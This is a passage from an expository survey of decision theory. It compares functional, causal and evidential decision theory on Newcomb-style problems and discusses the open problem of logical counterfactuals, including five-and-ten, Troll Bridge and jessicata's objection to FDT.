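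The defender who commented in 2022 wanted to settle such disputes by writing each thought experiment as a software test, running each theory on it, and seeing which strategy scored highest. This would force people to state how often the blackmailer makes mistakes and what she does when she makes one. But as Schwarz pointed out, someone still has to decide what counts as a pass. In his view, FDT fails every test in his essay.

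### Comparing theories over many problems

Daniel Hintze tried to make the comparison more systematic in his thesis *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014). By his definition, one procedure dominates another if it does well on every problem where the other does well, and also on some where the other does badly. He measures a procedure's performance by its expected utility before the agent enters the problem. He argues that timeless decision theory dominates CDT and EDT, and that updateless decision theory dominates timeless decision theory.

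This avoids judging a theory by one carefully chosen example. But measuring before the agent enters the problem amounts to using the average payoff, so refusing blackmail counts as a success from the start. The result also depends on which problems the class includes. With the button game added, a theory would no longer dominate if its own copy was in the other room.

Sjölander explicitly measures a decision theory by the average utility that would result if a policymaker got a whole population to follow it, perhaps through education. To do this, he treats the theory people follow as a variable in a causal model. He compares CDT and EDT with his own personal decision theory, which tells an agent to maximize the utility she herself would get, not the average in her population. If smoking is good for 60 percent of people and bad for the rest, agents who follow CDT and know only the correct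 averages all smoke, which is the right choice for 60 percent of them. Under personal decision theory, everyone makes the right choice for herself if she correctly judges how smoking would affect her. Sjölander suspects that some philosophers have always understood CDT as personal decision theory.

He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT, and personal decision theory at least as well as any other. The proof assumes that people have correct beliefs of the kind their theory uses, and that the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts. The result bears on a claim in *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that evidential agents do best in the smoking lesion problem, because they smoke less and so have better health on average. If everyone followed EDT, people would not smoke, whether or not they had the lesion. They would get cancer as often as before and lose the pleasure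 of smoking.

Sjölander's second assumption is a stricter relative of fairness, and Newcomb's problem violates it. If the predictor can detect which theory someone follows, the theory affects her winnings through the forecast as well as through her act. With the usual prizes, the average payoff of a theory is

$1,000 × P(its followers take both boxes) + $1,000,000 × P(the predictor expects them to take one)

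Causal agents take both boxes and, with a sufficiently accurate predictor, evidential agents take one. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast if people follow CDT instead of EDT. CDT has the higher average when

$1,000 > Δ × $1,000,000

Δ < 0.001

So what matters is how strongly the forecast responds to the theory. The following figures are invented:

| What the predictor relies on | Two-boxing forecasts under CDT | Two-boxing forecasts under EDT | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
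|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity that reveals how people decide | 99% | 1% | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Mostly age and education, with a slight trace of how people decide | 70% | 69.8% | $301,000 | $302,000 |
| Only age and education | 70% | 70% | $301,000 | $300,000 |

Sjölander doesn't include FDT, but he assumes that theories with the same advice lead to the same forecasts. An FDT agent would therefore earn as much as an EDT agent where FDT recommends one box, and as much as a CDT agent where it recommends both. If she knew whether the forecast depended on her decision procedure, she would get the higher figure in every row.

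This helps answer MacAskill's objection that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. For example, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He thinks FDT loses much of its appeal if it doesn't recommend taking one box here. But if teaching Scots and English people a different theory wouldn't change the forecasts, learning to take one box would cost them $1,000 each and gain them nothing.

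A causal theorist can accept the whole table and still take both boxes, because the table gives the effects of teaching people a theory before the predictor examines them. She could likewise accept the case for signing a contract in advance.

The table also shows that an agent can't work out which row she is in from the predictor's track record alone. A predictor who relied only on age and education could have an excellent record in a population where these happened to correlate with how people choose. To find Δ, someone would have to change how a randomly chosen group of people make decisions and see whether the forecasts changed too, which an agent who has just been shown two boxes can't do.

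## How an agent could know the logical structure

A functional agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure returned a different output. To answer, she uses a graph of everything that depends on that output. In the cases so far, the graph was part of the description, but an agent in the real world would have to work out its arrows herself. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding a way to do this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

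### Supposing the impossible

A function has only one output for a given input. If an agent's procedure returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, that is a mathematical fact, and the procedure could not have returned anything else. A "what if" about something logically impossible is called a counterpossible.

In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Let 1 stand for taking one box and 2 for taking both, and suppose the procedure returns 1. If we also assume that it returns 2, then 1 = 2. Subtracting 1 from each side gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000. So if the procedure returned "both boxes", an empty box would contain a million dollars.

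In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that mathematicians prove there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and accepting whatever follows, including an explicit contradiction. A functional agent who reasoned this way would conclude that if she took both boxes, box B would be empty, would hold a million dollars, and would hold a round square.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs would still be probabilities. While she imagines a different output, she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. But the axioms entail that her procedure does not return that output, and anything entailed by a certainty must have probability 1. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt a theorem by Joyce that derives expected utility from constraints on rational preference. Schwarz replies that the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

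His remaining worry is whether an agent who imagines a different output in one problem can assume that her procedure's outputs in other problems are unchanged. If she can't, she might pay the termite blackmailer because a procedure that led her to refuse him would also lead her to refuse the driver in the desert.

One answer is that mathematicians often reason sensibly about unproved claims that turn out to be impossible. In the 1980s, they showed that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce a very strange elliptic curve. No counterexample could exist, but the result helped lead to a proof. An agent who is still deliberating likewise doesn't know which outputs are impossible.

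In computability theory, some counterpossibles are true and others are false. No algorithm can decide which formulas of predicate logic are valid, or which programs halt. If we could decide validity, we could also decide halting, but we still couldn't decide which sentences of arithmetic are true. Mathematicians make this precise by asking what a program could compute if it had an "oracle" that answered questions about validity.

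These examples show that impossible suppositions can be useful, but FDT requires a different kind of supposition. Supposing an oracle adds an ability that no program has, whereas a functional agent has to suppose that an existing program returns something it doesn't return. The mathematicians working on Fermat's theorem would also have welcomed a contradiction, but a functional agent has to stop before she derives one.

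Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* answers the worry about probabilities by separating the agent's language from the theorist's. An agent can give probability 1 to a sentence she writes as "A and not A" if her "not" doesn't mean what the theorist's does. Her probabilities can still obey the usual rules when described in the theorist's language. This makes it possible to calculate expected utility, but doesn't determine which impossible worlds should count. Kocurek, who favors CDT, thinks there are several workable accounts of counterpossibles and leaves open which is best.

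### Whether two systems run the same procedure

Even with a good theory of counterpossibles, the agent would need to know where her procedure is running. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. They compute different functions if the foreign minus sign means what ours does, but the same function in different notation if it marks positive numbers. MacAskill thinks the only facts here are the two physical processes and how we interpret them. Whether Newcomb's predictor ran the agent's algorithm would then also depend on interpretation, and so would FDT's advice.

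The calculators themselves pose little problem for FDT, because both displays would be different if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum, whatever the minus sign means. Likewise, a predictor who records one-boxing with a private symbol still makes a forecast that varies with the agent's procedure.

MacAskill's broader point is harder to answer. Most accounts of computation match physical states to the steps of an algorithm, which can be done in many ways. If some process in the American economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different choice. A defender can require that the matching also work for inputs nobody has tried yet. A calculator passes this test because we can use it to find sums we don't know, while a matching made up after the fact fails. This requirement rules out the silliest cases, but it doesn't settle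 exactly how similar two procedures must be to count as the same algorithm.

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can change abruptly. Suppose a lesion influences both how people choose and whether their box is full. A functional agent takes both boxes. If we gradually make the process that fills the box more like a predictor, at some point she switches to one box. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. But if dependence comes in degrees, the switch is less mysterious. The values of the two acts change smoothly, and the advice changes when one overtakes the other, just as evidential advice does when the predictor's reliability passes 50.05 percent. However, an evidential agent can estimate reliability from a track record, while nobody knows how to measure the degree of a purely logical dependence.

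### What each theory would have to learn

MacDermott and colleagues make this difference precise with their mechanised causal graphs, in which an agent's decision rule is a variable of its own. In their definition, a functional agent chooses the rule r that maximizes

the expected value of U given do(rule = r)

in a graph whose arrows represent logical dependence.

Treating forecasts as dependent on the rule also prevents a paradox in transparent Newcomb. If the predictor forecasts only the act, an agent can make every forecast wrong by taking one box if box B is empty and both if it is full. The forecast would then depend on an act that itself depends on the forecast. The predictor avoids this loop by forecasting how the agent would respond to a full box, which is a fact about her rule.

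MacDermott and colleagues can describe, for most decision theories, how an agent might get the numbers she needs. An agent using EDT could watch similar agents face the problem and record what they saw, did and received. An agent using CDT could assign acts to similar agents at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. An agent using updateless CDT could randomly assign whole decision rules. But MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would work for FDT, even in principle.

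The twins show why assigning rules is not enough. An experimenter could change the program in one twin, or the file from which both programs are compiled, but neither change would alter what the original function returns. Each would replace the function in one or more machines, and the result would depend on which machines she chose.

Kocurek suggests that artificial agents could use machine learning to find the graphs that best help them maximize utility in typical situations. But someone first has to choose a measure of success. In mechanical blackmail, training on the payoff after a demand arrives would favor paying, while training on the average payoff could favor refusing. A graph learned this way could be useful, but it couldn't settle the dispute about which payoffs to count.

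### Proofs about acts not taken

An agent that knows its own code might do without a graph and try to prove what each act leads to. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can fail even in a trivial choice. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the value of the bill. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form

"If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y."

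If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. Let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." The agent can then reason as follows:

1. If there is a proof of S, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
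3. So if there is a proof of S, S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of S.

The agent therefore takes the $5, provided it searches long enough. Nothing in the proof is false, because the agent doesn't take the $10, which makes every statement of the form "if the agent takes the $10, then X" true. Löb's theorem also lets two FairBots cooperate, but that proof is about what they actually do, while this agent uses the same kind of proof to judge an act it rejects.

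One remedy is called "playing chicken". Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take a particular bill, and it takes that bill if it finds such a proof. This prevents the spurious proof as long as the axioms are consistent. The agent can prove from the rules of the problem that taking the $10 would get it $10. If it could prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing, the two results together would prove that it doesn't take the $10. It would then take the $10, and the axioms would be inconsistent.

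### Conditioning on mathematical facts

An agent could instead assign probabilities to statements about its own output and condition on them. This is logical EDT, the evidential version of FDT that some functional decision theorists hope to develop. Conditional on taking the $10, the agent would be certain of getting $10, provided it gave that act a positive probability.

Abram Demski's Troll Bridge is a problem for this approach. An agent can stay where it is, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if the bridge holds and −10 if it collapses. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and the axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. Almost everyone believes that arithmetic is consistent, so it seems the agent should cross. Suppose, however, that it is certain of everything it can prove, and that it can prove the following about itself:

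1. If there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
2. It would then cross only if its reasoning was inconsistent.
3. In that case the troll would blow up the bridge, so crossing really would lead to −10.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.

The agent stays where it is because it treats crossing as a sign that mathematics is inconsistent, much as Eve treated taking the $100 as a sign of a cosmic ray. Eve's mistake came partly from an odd prior, but this agent reaches its conclusion by proof. Playing chicken doesn't help, because crossing in response to a proof that it will stay would also indicate an inconsistency. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* includes a comment that raises this difficulty.

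A functional agent with the right graph would cross, because the consistency of arithmetic shouldn't depend on what she decides. But this independence is awkward for FDT. If her procedure in fact returns "stay", arithmetic proves that it does. If it had returned "cross" and arithmetic still proved everything it proves now, arithmetic would have proved something false. It is obvious to us that the graph should have no arrow from her decision to the consistency of arithmetic, but we can't derive this from logic alone.

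### A logical do-operator

The remaining approach is to define an operator that does for logical facts what Pearl's does for physical ones. In a graph of physical causes, everything downstream of an act is still in the future, so the agent can't have observed it. In a logical graph, she can. The hitchhiker in the city has already seen that the driver rescued her, although the rescue is downstream of her procedure's output. A logical do-operator therefore has to specify both whether to erase the arrows into the output and whether to forget what the agent has observed downstream of it. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the four combinations give these results:

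| | Remembers the rescue | Forgets the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves arrows into the output | Refuses to pay (ordinary EDT) | Pays |
| Erases arrows into the output | Refuses to pay | Pays |

Only forgetting makes a difference in the hitchhiker case. Erasing arrows matters in cases like the smoking lesion, where the choice and the payoff have a common cause.

The agent still needs to find the arrows. One idea is to use patterns of independence, as researchers do with physical causes. Before she finishes deliberating, an agent is uncertain about her procedure's output, her act and the forecast. The act and the forecast are correlated, but once she knows the output, neither tells her anything more about the other. This fits a graph in which the output influences both. Unfortunately, it fits two other graphs equally well:

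- act → output → forecast
- forecast → output → act

On the last of these, changing the output would not change the forecast, so a functional agent would take both boxes. With physical causes, we could choose between the graphs by intervening or by noting which event came first. But logical facts have no dates, and nobody can intervene on them. Adding more variables to the graph would often narrow the choice, but it isn't guaranteed to settle the arrows that matter.

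The method also works only if the agent doesn't already know the facts, since facts she is certain of can't be correlated for her. She might return to an earlier stage of her reasoning, or use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. Another proposal, which doesn't require ignorance, compares proofs and counts two facts as related if an argument for one makes it easier to write an argument for the other. This might detect a connection, but it doesn't by itself determine the connection's direction.

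Tracing the procedure through computer code is not a complete answer either. Suppose that the agent's procedure F returns 1, and that a machine always pays her $500. Its program could be

pay 500

or

pay 500 + 1,000,000 × (F − 1)

Since F − 1 is zero, the two programs always pay the same amount. But if we replace F with 2, the first still pays $500 and the second pays $1,000,500. So the function the machine computes doesn't settle whether the payment depends on F. We could look at which program it runs, but then a predictor who forecast correctly without running F might not count as depending on F. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted two calculators to be linked by the function they compute, however their circuits work.

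### Jessicata's objection

jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, published on October 26, argues that these attempts are looking for something that doesn't exist. The title refers to the fable in which mice agree to put a bell on a cat but can't say who will do it. Her target is the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares published, and she excludes timeless decision theory, updateless decision theory and logical EDT.

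jessicata first argues for a weaker claim, that finding the logical arrows is difficult, impossible or ill-posed. Yudkowsky and Soares in one place call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", but she thinks it is both. She herself believes the stronger claim that the problem is ill-posed, because there are no correct arrows to find. If so, FDT is undefined, and further work could not make it precise.

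Her definitions use Turing machines, which are mathematical models of computer programs. She begins with a consistent mathematical theory, such as Peano arithmetic, that can prove that a program halts on a given input whenever it does, and can prove which output it returns. A "computational logical counterfactual" is a supposition that contradicts the facts about what a program does, for example that it returns one output when it really returns another. Her definition also covers some suppositions that imply such a falsehood.

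The definition causes trouble for FDT because the formal theory can prove what a decision procedure returns by following the calculation to the end. Adding a different output to the theory therefore makes it inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement.

Some false claims about programs are consistent with the theory. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that a program that searches it for a contradiction, and halts only on finding one, will never halt. We can therefore add the false claim that this program halts, and the theory will remain consistent. But this doesn't help with a procedure that finishes and returns an act, which is the kind FDT needs.

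A defender might say that the agent doesn't know her output yet, so both outputs are still possible as far as she can tell. This is true of anyone with limited time to think. However, as a comment on *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* points out, conditioning on an output differs from asking what would be true if the output were different. If conditioning is enough, the agent is following logical EDT, which jessicata did not set out to refute and which has trouble with the bridge.

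A different answer is that deterministic agents already use "what ifs" without contradiction. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a story published a month later but not as a reply to jessicata, makes this point. A robot that promised the fastest route takes an hour to deliver a pizza. The customer simulates a different launch and shows that the pizza would have arrived in 15 minutes. The robot objects that a simulation of the whole station, including the robot's own program, could never contain that launch, and claims that the other route would have taken six hours. The judge accepts the customer's simulation. Other delivery robots have tried simulating the whole station, but each saw only a copy of itself starting another simulation, until the computer ran out of memory.

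The customer's model works because it leaves the launch open. It doesn't specify what the robot's program returns, so it can't contradict the program. This is a good defense of ordinary planning, and it suits CDT well. It is less helpful to a functional agent, because she also has to decide how to model a predictor's forecast. She could treat the forecast as a fixed fact, as a causal agent would, or make it vary with her choice. Leaving her choice open in the model doesn't settle which she should do.

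### Varying the procedure instead of its output

Schwarz suggests avoiding impossible suppositions. An agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here", which might have been true even if it isn't. Kocurek develops this idea. The number of planets could have been seven, although the number eight could not have been seven. Similarly, "my decision procedure returns 'both boxes'" could have been true if the agent had had a different procedure, even though her actual procedure could never return "both boxes".

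Kocurek thinks this version of FDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the smoking lesion and staying in Damascus. It also suits people, who seldom know exactly how they decide. The theory needs counterpossibles only if the agent is certain which function describes her decisions, and stays certain of it while she imagines a different output. That may be true of an artificial agent that can read its own code, which is the kind of agent FDT was originally meant for.

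*two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (jessicata, 2020) describes such an agent, a robot that learns its source code, takes act X while believing that it could have taken Y, and then finds that the code always returns X in that situation. One alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. The other, "policy-dependent source code", has the robot suppose that a different choice would have come from different code. The robot keeps every mathematical fact but sets aside its observation of its code. An updateless agent already sets aside its observations in other cases, so this is a natural extension.

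It avoids the contradiction, but the agent still has to decide what else would be different. Suppose two robots have the same code because a factory copied it from one file. An error in one robot's memory would have changed only that robot's code, whereas a different file would have changed the code of both. With the usual prizes, the robot should cooperate if there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that its twin's code would have changed too. That chance depends on the robots' history, which is easier to investigate than impossible worlds. But this approach doesn't cover the alien calculator, which shares no file with ours and agrees with it only because both do arithmetic.

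### Which verdicts would survive

If there are no logical counterfactuals, most of FDT's advice is still available from other theories. MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories in the first three problems below, and the last two columns follow from the same definitions:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, box full | Twin prisoner's dilemma | XOR blackmail | Smoking lesion, no tickle |
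|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperates | Refuses | Refrains |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defects | Refuses | Smokes |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperates | Refuses | Smokes |

Updateless CDT takes one box here only if the agent chooses as if she were setting her rule before the predictor examined it. If the entries in Death's appointment book also came from studying her, she can then treat the book the same way and stay in Damascus.

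Only the twin case requires something other than physical causes, and updateless EDT gives the same answer there without logical arrows. Giving up those arrows would mean losing a single theory that recommends both cooperating with a twin and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. MacDermott and colleagues don't think this matters much, since philosophers doubt that the smoking lesion is well defined. They conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

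That is a reasonable conclusion for an agent who is uncertain how she decides. She can learn from other agents how different rules turn out, and she can condition on having any rule she gives nonzero probability. But a program that has proved what its own code returns gives every other output probability zero, so updateless EDT can't condition on those outputs either. To avoid this, the program would have to ignore its own code or choose before finishing the proof.
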